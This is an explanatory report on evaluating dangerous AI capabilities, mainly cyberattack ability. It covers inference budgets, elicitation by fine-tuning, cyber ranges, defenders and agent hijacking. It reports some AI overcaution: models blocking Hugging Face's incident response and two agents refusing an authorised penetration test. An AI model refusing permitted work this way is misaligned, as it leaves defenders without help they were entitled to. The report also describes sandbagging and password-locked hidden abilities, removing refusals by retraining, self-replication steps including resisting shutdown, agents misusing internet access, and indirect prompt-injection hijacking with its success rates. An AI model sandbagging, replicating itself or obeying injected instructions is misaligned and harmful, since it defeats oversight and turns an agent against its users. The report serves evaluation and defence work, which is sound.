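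A simpler calculation uses the 30% success rate directly: 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. But because that rate is estimated from only ten attempts, the result is too low on average. The combinatorial formula is correct on average if the attempts are independent and k is no larger than n. It can still be far off for a single task, so testers should make many more attempts than k. With seven successes in ten, for instance, every group of five contains a success and the estimate is exactly 1, although five failures in a row remain possible.

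Pass@k reflects an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. An attacker with an exploit can easily check it by running it on their own copy of the target software. Checking is much harder for someone with ten protocols for growing a virus, since each might take weeks of laboratory work to test. Without a reliable check, the attacker has to choose an attempt some other way, such as asking another model to pick the best one, and the success rate after selection may be well below pass@k.

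Feedback can also improve later attempts within a single run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this by letting models submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra submissions added about 9 points to the success rate when a model was told only that its answer had been saved, and about 25 when it was told whether each answer was right. Testers should give this kind of feedback if the attacker in the threat model would have it, as someone testing an exploit would.

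The number of attempts an evaluation should allow also depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who has downloaded a program can search it for flaws thousands of times without the owner noticing, but one inside a monitored company network may trip an alarm on the first mistake, after which the defenders change the passwords and fix the flaw.

In a hypothetical example, an attack succeeds 5% of the time. If the attacker can try 50 times without consequences, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if each attempt also has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, only the remaining 75% of attempts fail quietly and let the attacker try again. The chance of ever succeeding is then 5/(5 + 20) = 20%, even with unlimited attempts. A report that gave only pass@50, the 92% figure, would greatly overstate the chance of success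 for an attacker who can be caught.

### How success rises with the inference budget

A larger budget gives an agent time to explore, check its work, recover from mistakes and finish tasks that the evaluation would otherwise have cut short. Raising the token limit isn't always enough, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. McFadyen and colleagues therefore used *compaction*, in which the model replaces the earlier part of its record with a summary and continues from there.

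In METR's 2024 tests, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that newer models kept improving with much larger budgets. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities, ran the models on their private cyber tasks. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

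AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget would double about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling would add a little over 5 points. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model nearly always fails.

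Ordinary criminals could afford the larger runs. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay much more in total because they repeat many tasks many times. To find a sensible budget, Irregular proposes calculating the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $100 and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need a larger one.

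AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, explains why small token budgets affect the hardest tasks most. On AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

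The token budget has a large effect on a system's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI estimated that, at an 80% success rate on narrow cyber tasks, the leading models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at the larger budget.

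The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI puts the longest task in its narrow cyber suite at 12 hours. AISI also reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both far exceeded its earlier trend, solved nearly all the longest tasks in the suite even with 2.5 million tokens. AISI can't learn much more about those models from a larger budget until it adds harder tasks. On simulated corporate and industrial networks, which are harder, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

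### Reading a curve instead of a score

If evaluators plot the success rate against the token budget, readers can look up how often a model succeeds at the budget each attacker in the threat model could afford. Suppose model A succeeds 40% of the time at every budget, while model B succeeds 30% of the time at 2 million tokens and 60% at 50 million. A test run only at 2 million tokens would rank A as more dangerous, which is correct for an attacker limited to that budget but wrong for one who can afford 50 million.

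The slope at the right end also shows whether the evaluators stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. A model that scores 62% at 25 million tokens and 65% at 50 million is still gaining at a rate of about 10 points per tenfold increase, so 65% is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues count growth of less than 1 point as weak. All ten models that they examined on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still growing faster than that at 50 million tokens.

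The curves flatten much earlier on some other benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

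A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because another way of using the same tokens may work better. When McFadyen and colleagues divided each HealthBench token budget among ten independent attempts, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Splitting the budget helped much less on software and mathematics tasks, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

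### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples. It can remove refusals and bad habits that persist under every prompt the tester has tried. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. The tester also needs access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service, and either good demonstrations or a reliable way to grade answers. A hostile actor who has the weights could also fine-tune the model.

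If a model can plan a cyberattack after training on thousands of demonstrations, the tester can't easily tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the training. The distinction matters little if the attacker in the threat model could do the same training, but it matters a lot if the attacker can only send prompts to a hosted model, because that attacker can use only the abilities a prompt can bring out.

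### Testing elicitation on models with a hidden ability

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement may not know whether the model lacks the ability or the fine-tuning failed. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this problem using models with known hidden abilities. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

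The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked other subjects, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

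Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below its level with the password, however many answers they used. Even good demonstrations left a large gap on the task of explaining code errors. The researchers think this was because the strong model had learned that task through a different kind of training, which produced better explanations than the demonstrations did. Fine-tuning also worked poorly when the demonstrations came only from subjects the researchers had never locked.

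They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This needs a grader but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance at writing code and explaining errors, but did badly in mathematics when the model's visible behaviour imitated a very weak model. The model then almost never produced a correct solution, so training had little to reward.

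These results are encouraging for evaluators who have good demonstrations, but the hidden abilities may have been unusually easy to find. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers had first trained the model to do the task well. In a small experiment, toy models trained from the start to hide the ability needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned to hide it later, through fine-tuning. The models were also tiny by current standards. The experiments do not show how well the same methods would work on a large model whose ability is hidden for some other reason, including *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming on a test).

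### When elicitation gives an upper bound on risk

A successful test shows that a model can do at least this much, but a developer deciding whether to release the model wants to know the upper limit of what it can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes four steps by which a developer could try to establish such a limit. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month, and builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one. The developer then elicits the best possible performance on the test and uses it to estimate an upper limit on the real risk.

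The limit has to cover two sources of danger. One is people who improve the model or misuse it skilfully. The developer can hire a team to stand in for them and compare the two groups' skill and labour. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably outnumber and outclass all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model. It would not outclass everyone who publishes better scaffolds and training methods, so the developer has to repeat the test as those methods improve. Repeating the test works only while the model stays on secure servers, because once someone has copied the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw or restrict the model in response to a new result.

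The other danger is that the model behaves differently in real use than it did in the test. If the developer tests by prompting, Redwood asks them to use a version of the model trained to help with any request, including harmful ones. The developer should then list the ways this version might still underperform, such as a leftover aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating human limitations, and argue that the training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest to rule out because a model might do it only on the few tasks that matter most.

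Redwood thought that the models of the time were barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires, so that prompting was enough. A developer would need fresh evidence for each more capable model. If sandbagging is plausible, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, but then has to defend three further claims:

- *The training covers the problem.* If the model would underperform on the test, it also underperforms on some of the training tasks. With only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, the model might underperform on a single task that happens to be in the test.
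- *The training penalises underperformance.* This fails if human experts cannot demonstrate or recognise the best the model can do. The model's best strategy may also be unlike a person's. In one set of research tasks that Redwood cites, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.
- *The training works.* There may be too few demonstrations, for example, or the ability may be one that develops over weeks of use and that training cannot easily reproduce.

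Redwood recommends testing such arguments on models with known hidden abilities, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and using several kinds of hiding in case one is easy to undo. Researchers can only use this kind of test to check whether elicitation recovers an ability they already know how to reveal, so they cannot build one for an ability that every known method misses.

Even careful evaluators rely partly on what a developer tells them. METR judged that further development of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk for the threats it examined. It based this judgment on its own test results, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about the model's expected capabilities, training, elicitation and affordances.

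## Attackers, safeguards and defenders

An agent that breaks into a simulated network in every run may still be of little use to a criminal. The version on sale may refuse to help, or the target's security staff may notice the intrusion and stop it. To estimate the danger, evaluators have to match the test to a particular attacker and target.

### Turning a threat model into test conditions

An *attacker specification* lists the skill, money, time and form of access that the evaluator assumes the attacker has. Each of these sets some of the test conditions:

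- *Skill* determines how much human help the agent gets. A novice would type in a goal and wait, but an expert would correct the agent when it went wrong. A test without such help understates what the expert could do.
- *Money* sets the inference budget and, if the attacker can retrain the model, the budget for fine-tuning.
- *Time* limits the length of each run and the number of attempts.
- *Access* determines which safeguards the attacker faces. Someone using the public interface faces all of them. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing.

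An attacker can get the weights by stealing them or by downloading a public release. A thief able to break into an AI company is probably skilled and well funded, so the evaluator should assume a large budget. A public release makes the weights available to everyone, including those attackers.

The specification also covers the attacker's tools and starting position. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it gave agents internet access in its cyber tests to mirror the tools an attacker would have. Some agents then used that access against real people.

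The agents' starting position limits what can be concluded from a test on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest *cyber range* (a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts an attack of many steps). The range represents a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the outside, though they still had no passwords. The test therefore shows what the agents could do once partly inside the network, but not how often they would get that far. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test the outside and inside starting positions separately.

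### Safeguards on, safeguards off and modified weights

Evaluators can test the same model in three conditions, and readers often mistake a result from one for a result from another.

| Condition | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | Tests the product as sold, and tries to get around its refusals and filters | What can a user of the deployed product obtain? |
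| Safeguards off | Tests a version without refusals or filters | What could the model do if the safeguards failed? |
| Weights modified | Trains the model to stop refusing and to get better at the harmful task | What is the worst that someone with a copy of the weights could do? |

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The 0% score correctly measured what an ordinary user would get, but not the model's knowledge.

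AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards off, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal in every completed run. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI responded that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that customers need separate vetting to use its cybersecurity functions. An ordinary subscriber would probably get much less help than AISI's testers did, but the safeguards-off result still matters if someone gets past the limits or steals the weights.

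A hypothetical agent completes 60% of a set of attacks with safeguards off and 3% with safeguards on. The safeguards stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so the developer depends on them heavily. If the agent had completed only 4% with safeguards off, the 3% would mainly reflect the model's limited ability. A reader needs both figures to tell these cases apart.

The safeguards-on figure also depends on how good the testers are at *jailbreaking*, or writing prompts that get around a model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem in their biology tests by comparing gpt-oss with a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had trained to comply with any request. They treated the helpful-only model's score as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the public o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking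 parts.

Safeguards can also obstruct defenders. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to use commercial models to analyse a real attack on its systems. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish incident response from misuse. A test with safeguards on should therefore include requests from defenders and count how many the product refuses.

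### Fine-tuning an open model for the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how often the released model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that this doesn't account for an attacker retraining the model. They trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models OpenAI was about to release, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and reported the results in August 2025.

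Their attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker cannot build a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning for both parts of the attack:

- *Removing refusals.* They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.
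- *Improving the dangerous skill.* For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some from WMDP. They also had o3 insert mistakes into published laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a terminal and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

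They compared the result with o3 and, in biology, also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most of OpenAI's tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

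The training hardly helped in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on promising approaches.

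OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released the weights.

The study is a much better guide to the risks of an open release than a refusal rate is, but it leaves two large uncertainties. First, its worst-case estimate reflects only what one team achieved. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their scaffolds were simple, and that an attacker might benefit from restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

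The second uncertainty is that Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so the study probably understates what those models can do and overstates how much gpt-oss adds. Correcting this error would make the added risk look smaller, so it does not undermine the decision to release. But Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them appearing to add much. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds to that of existing models.

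Progress since then has made the absolute risk more important. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited AISI reporting that open-weight models lag the leading models by four to six months. Help Net Security quotes his estimate that open models will likely match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. The 2025 cyber result was reassuring because the model lacked the general skills to carry out a long attack, and fine-tuning could not easily supply them. If an open model already has those skills, an attacker may only need to remove its refusals, which was the easy part of OpenAI's experiment.

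### What defenders would change

Most published cyber results come from networks that nobody was defending. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, had already listed hacking contests' poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons to build custom ranges instead of reusing those contests.

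Penalties for detection matter most to attackers who need many attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their retrained model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They thought that needing so many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

A network can resist attack in two ways that evaluators should test separately. *Hardening* makes the network hard to break into even when nobody is watching, for example by encrypting internal traffic. In *active defence*, people or software notice the intruder and respond, for example by locking an account or disconnecting a machine.

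Zero Energy mainly tested hardening. It had encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated software that protects individual machines, but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The two Astra models succeeded despite this level of hardening.

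It doesn't show that they could have avoided a security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour and isolated the affected machines in the second would have had time to interrupt even the fastest run, but one that left the alerts until Monday morning might have been too late. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports Haigh's similar view that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. The timings are only a rough guide, because an agent that had to avoid detection might work more slowly.

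AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is reasonable as a claim about capability, since better scaffolds or a larger budget could improve the results. But attacks on real companies could succeed less often than attacks in the range, because a good security team might stop an attack that succeeded in every run of the test.

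Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues measured the effect of active defence more directly in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). They ran an attacking agent against the same simulated networks with and without a defending agent that hardened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded. They tried three arrangements: one defender on a machine at a critical point in the network, a separate defender on each machine, and one defender with full control of all the machines.

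The attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its objectives without defenders, depending on the network, and 0% to 55% with them. The most effective arrangement cut the attacker's success from 100% to 0% on both a 6-machine and a 30-machine network. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a simulated company, the defender cut the attacker's speed to a third and the number of compromised machines by 45%, but did not stop the attack.

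The simulated company also showed that early detection isn't enough. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as it had with no defender at all.

These results are good evidence that a score from an undefended network can greatly overstate success against a defended one, but weaker evidence about how much real defenders would help. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell the smaller defending model and some of the ranges. In one arrangement, the defender had full control of every machine, and few real security teams could use such control as freely. A real team also has to keep the business running, so a defended range needs simulated employees, because without them a defender could get a perfect score by locking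 every account.

*Synthetic APTs* (2026) adds another useful measurement, the time between the attacker's first observable action and the defender's first detection. Its defending agent starts 30 minutes before the attacker, so the detection times may not apply to a team surprised by an attack.

Evidence on how well current models avoid detection is mixed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading systems can sometimes modify their attack code to get past a machine's defences. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on multi-stage attacks rose from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, while success on evasion tasks barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Getting better at breaking in may therefore not make a model better at staying hidden. This conclusion is tentative because the evasion tasks came from a suite of only 22 challenges in three areas.

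Evaluators should still test undefended networks, because many real ones are poorly defended. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies without human help. He also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But success in a weakly protected range could not establish that a model can compromise well-protected targets, so that claim requires a different test. OpenAI's safety policy defines "Critical", the level above High, partly by whether a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

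### When the agent is the target

An attacker may not need access to a capable model if the victim already uses one. In *agent hijacking*, the attacker hides instructions in something the victim's agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If the agent follows them, it uses its permissions against the victim. An agent that can read a company's files and send email could send those files to a stranger.

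The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published an early set of tests in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplaces, travel services, chat channels and banks. In each test, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a legitimate task and came across text with instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful task. CAISI added several harmful tasks, including running an untrusted program and sending out all of a user's cloud files.

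The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then used some of the workplace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Someone who had tested the model only against the old attacks would have thought it fairly secure. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's setup.

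Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate over five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always include a success, so nearly every attempt must have failed in some scenarios. CAISI recommends reporting each harmful task separately, because stealing a user's largest files does far more damage than sending a harmless email, even if the theft succeeds less often.

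*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives more recent figures, from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition's rate of a few per cent includes every failed idea from hundreds of people, while CAISI's 81% is the success rate of the best attack its team found, so the gap between them doesn't show that hijacking declined. Other published rates also measure different things. Siddik cites one attack that stored hostile text in an agent's memory 98% of the time, but the text later took effect only 60% of the time.

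The competition is more useful for comparing models that faced the same participants. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that participants hijacked every model at least once and that more capable models were not uniformly harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. Some types of attack worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios. Gray Swan has since run more rounds, including one in August 2026, according to Reflection AI. Repeating the competition helps because developers can train their models to resist known attacks.

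Even the lowest rate may not be very reassuring. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 hostile emails has about a 39% chance of hijacking the agent at least once. The real chance could be lower if the operator notices the first few emails and blocks the sender, or much higher if the attacker starts with an attack that already works on a similar agent.

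## Cyber ranges and long autonomous tasks

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one or two skills in isolation. To take over a company's network, an attacker has to find its machines, steal a password, use it to reach other machines, and keep going like this for hours or days. An agent might be good at each of these skills and still fail to carry out the whole attack. Evaluators have therefore built longer tests, and some have measured agents on real networks and real jobs.

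### What makes a task realistic

Real work differs from a typical benchmark item in several ways:

- *Length.* In a long task, an agent has more chances to forget what it has learned, repeat itself or give up too early.
- *Dependence between steps.* If an agent fails to steal a password, it can't log in to the machine that the password protects.
- *Irrelevant material.* A hacking puzzle contains little besides the puzzle, while a company network has thousands of files and machines that are useless to the attacker.
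- *Real software.* Commercial products have quirks that a simplified copy leaves out.
- *Costs of error.* On a live system, a wrong command can crash a server or alert the security team.
- *Judgement.* A program can check whether an exploit works, but it can't easily check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

Dependence between steps strongly affects scores. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish the attack only 3% of the time (0.9³²), but one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would finish it 72% of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so these figures are too pessimistic, but a slightly more reliable model can still go from almost never finishing a long task to usually finishing it. It is therefore useful to record how far each attempt got, because completion rates may stay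 near zero while agents improve.

### The Last Ones

*The Last Ones* is a simulated corporate network that AISI uses to test whether an agent can carry out an attack from beginning to end. The tester gives the agent access to the network, tells it to attack, and lets it use up to 100 million tokens. The agent starts by finding out what is on the network, and the attack is complete when the agent controls the entire network. In a note published in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits a security company with designing and building its ranges.

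AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. An earlier estimate was 14 hours, so the figure is approximate. For each model, AISI reports the average number of steps completed and how many attempts reached the end.

The steps vary in difficulty. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps account for only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of human work (43%).

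In April 2026, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, and it took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. The averages alone don't show that the newer model sometimes took over the whole network.

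OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the attack, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 3% to 56% for 2 in 10. On AISI's hardest isolated hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, 71.4% to 68.6%.

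Another AISI range, the seven-step Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the equipment. When each step depends on the one before, an early failure leaves the later skills untested. Testers can get around this by starting some attempts partway through. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview had completed both ranges by May.

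Both ranges lack active defenders, and AISI expected such environments would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Even the hardened Zero Energy did not stop the two Astra models. Range designers also make sure that a route to the goal exists, whereas an attacker on a real network might search for days without knowing whether there is anything to find.

### Testing the parts of self-replication

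Self-replication is another long task in which later steps depend on earlier ones. An AI system that copies itself without permission has to obtain its own weights, get a computer powerful enough to run them, install and start the copy, and keep it running when someone tries to shut it down. Letting an agent attempt all of this on real systems would be dangerous, but evaluators can test each part with stand-ins, such as a dummy file in place of the weights and a simulated cloud provider.

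An agent that succeeds at each of these four parts 80% of the time would complete the whole sequence about 41% of the time, if the parts are independent. The real figure could well be lower, because the tester sets up a clean starting point for each part. An agent replicating on its own would have to deal with errors from its earlier steps, such as a copy of the weights with a missing file.

Component tests are more informative when an agent fails. If a well-elicited agent never manages to obtain a computer, it can't replicate without help, however good it is at the other parts. But this conclusion depends on permissions, because an agent whose operator gives it a cloud account with a large budget doesn't need to obtain a computer itself.

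### Agents and professionals on a live network

Companies pay *penetration testers* to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten of these professionals with AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and staff and students were using them during the test.

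The researchers gave each participant a student-level account and a virtual machine with standard hacking software. They paid the professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The rules prohibited destructive actions and limited which systems participants could attack. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. None of the agents went outside the permitted systems.

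Six of the agent setups used existing scaffolds. The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents and a separate module checks their findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the assigned work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted.

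Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity. The severity points were 8 for a critical vulnerability, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. The complexity points were

- D + E if the participant exploited the vulnerability
- D − 0.2E if the participant only confirmed that it existed

where D is how hard it was to detect and E is how hard it was to exploit. For example, a critical vulnerability with D = 4 and E = 5 would be worth 8 + 4 + 5 = 17 points with a working exploit, but only 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 without one.

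The table shows some of the results:

| Rank | Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
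| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It came second on severity points alone and third on complexity points alone, so its rank doesn't depend much on how the researchers combined the two. Three other systems found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still exploring the network. ARTEMIS used some of the same models as the two systems that refused, so the refusals depended on the scaffold and prompts as well as the model.

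Scores on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges, would not have predicted these results. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. One likely reason is that a short challenge gives a scaffold few opportunities to help with planning and memory. Codex declared the task finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept working by summarising its progress and starting new sessions.

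The agents were also wrong more often than the professionals. Nearly half the findings that the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS submitted were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. False alarms matter a great deal to a company that has to investigate each one, but they may matter less to a criminal, who can try each finding and discard those that don't work, unless the failed attempts attract attention. The agents also had trouble with programs that require clicking through a graphical interface.

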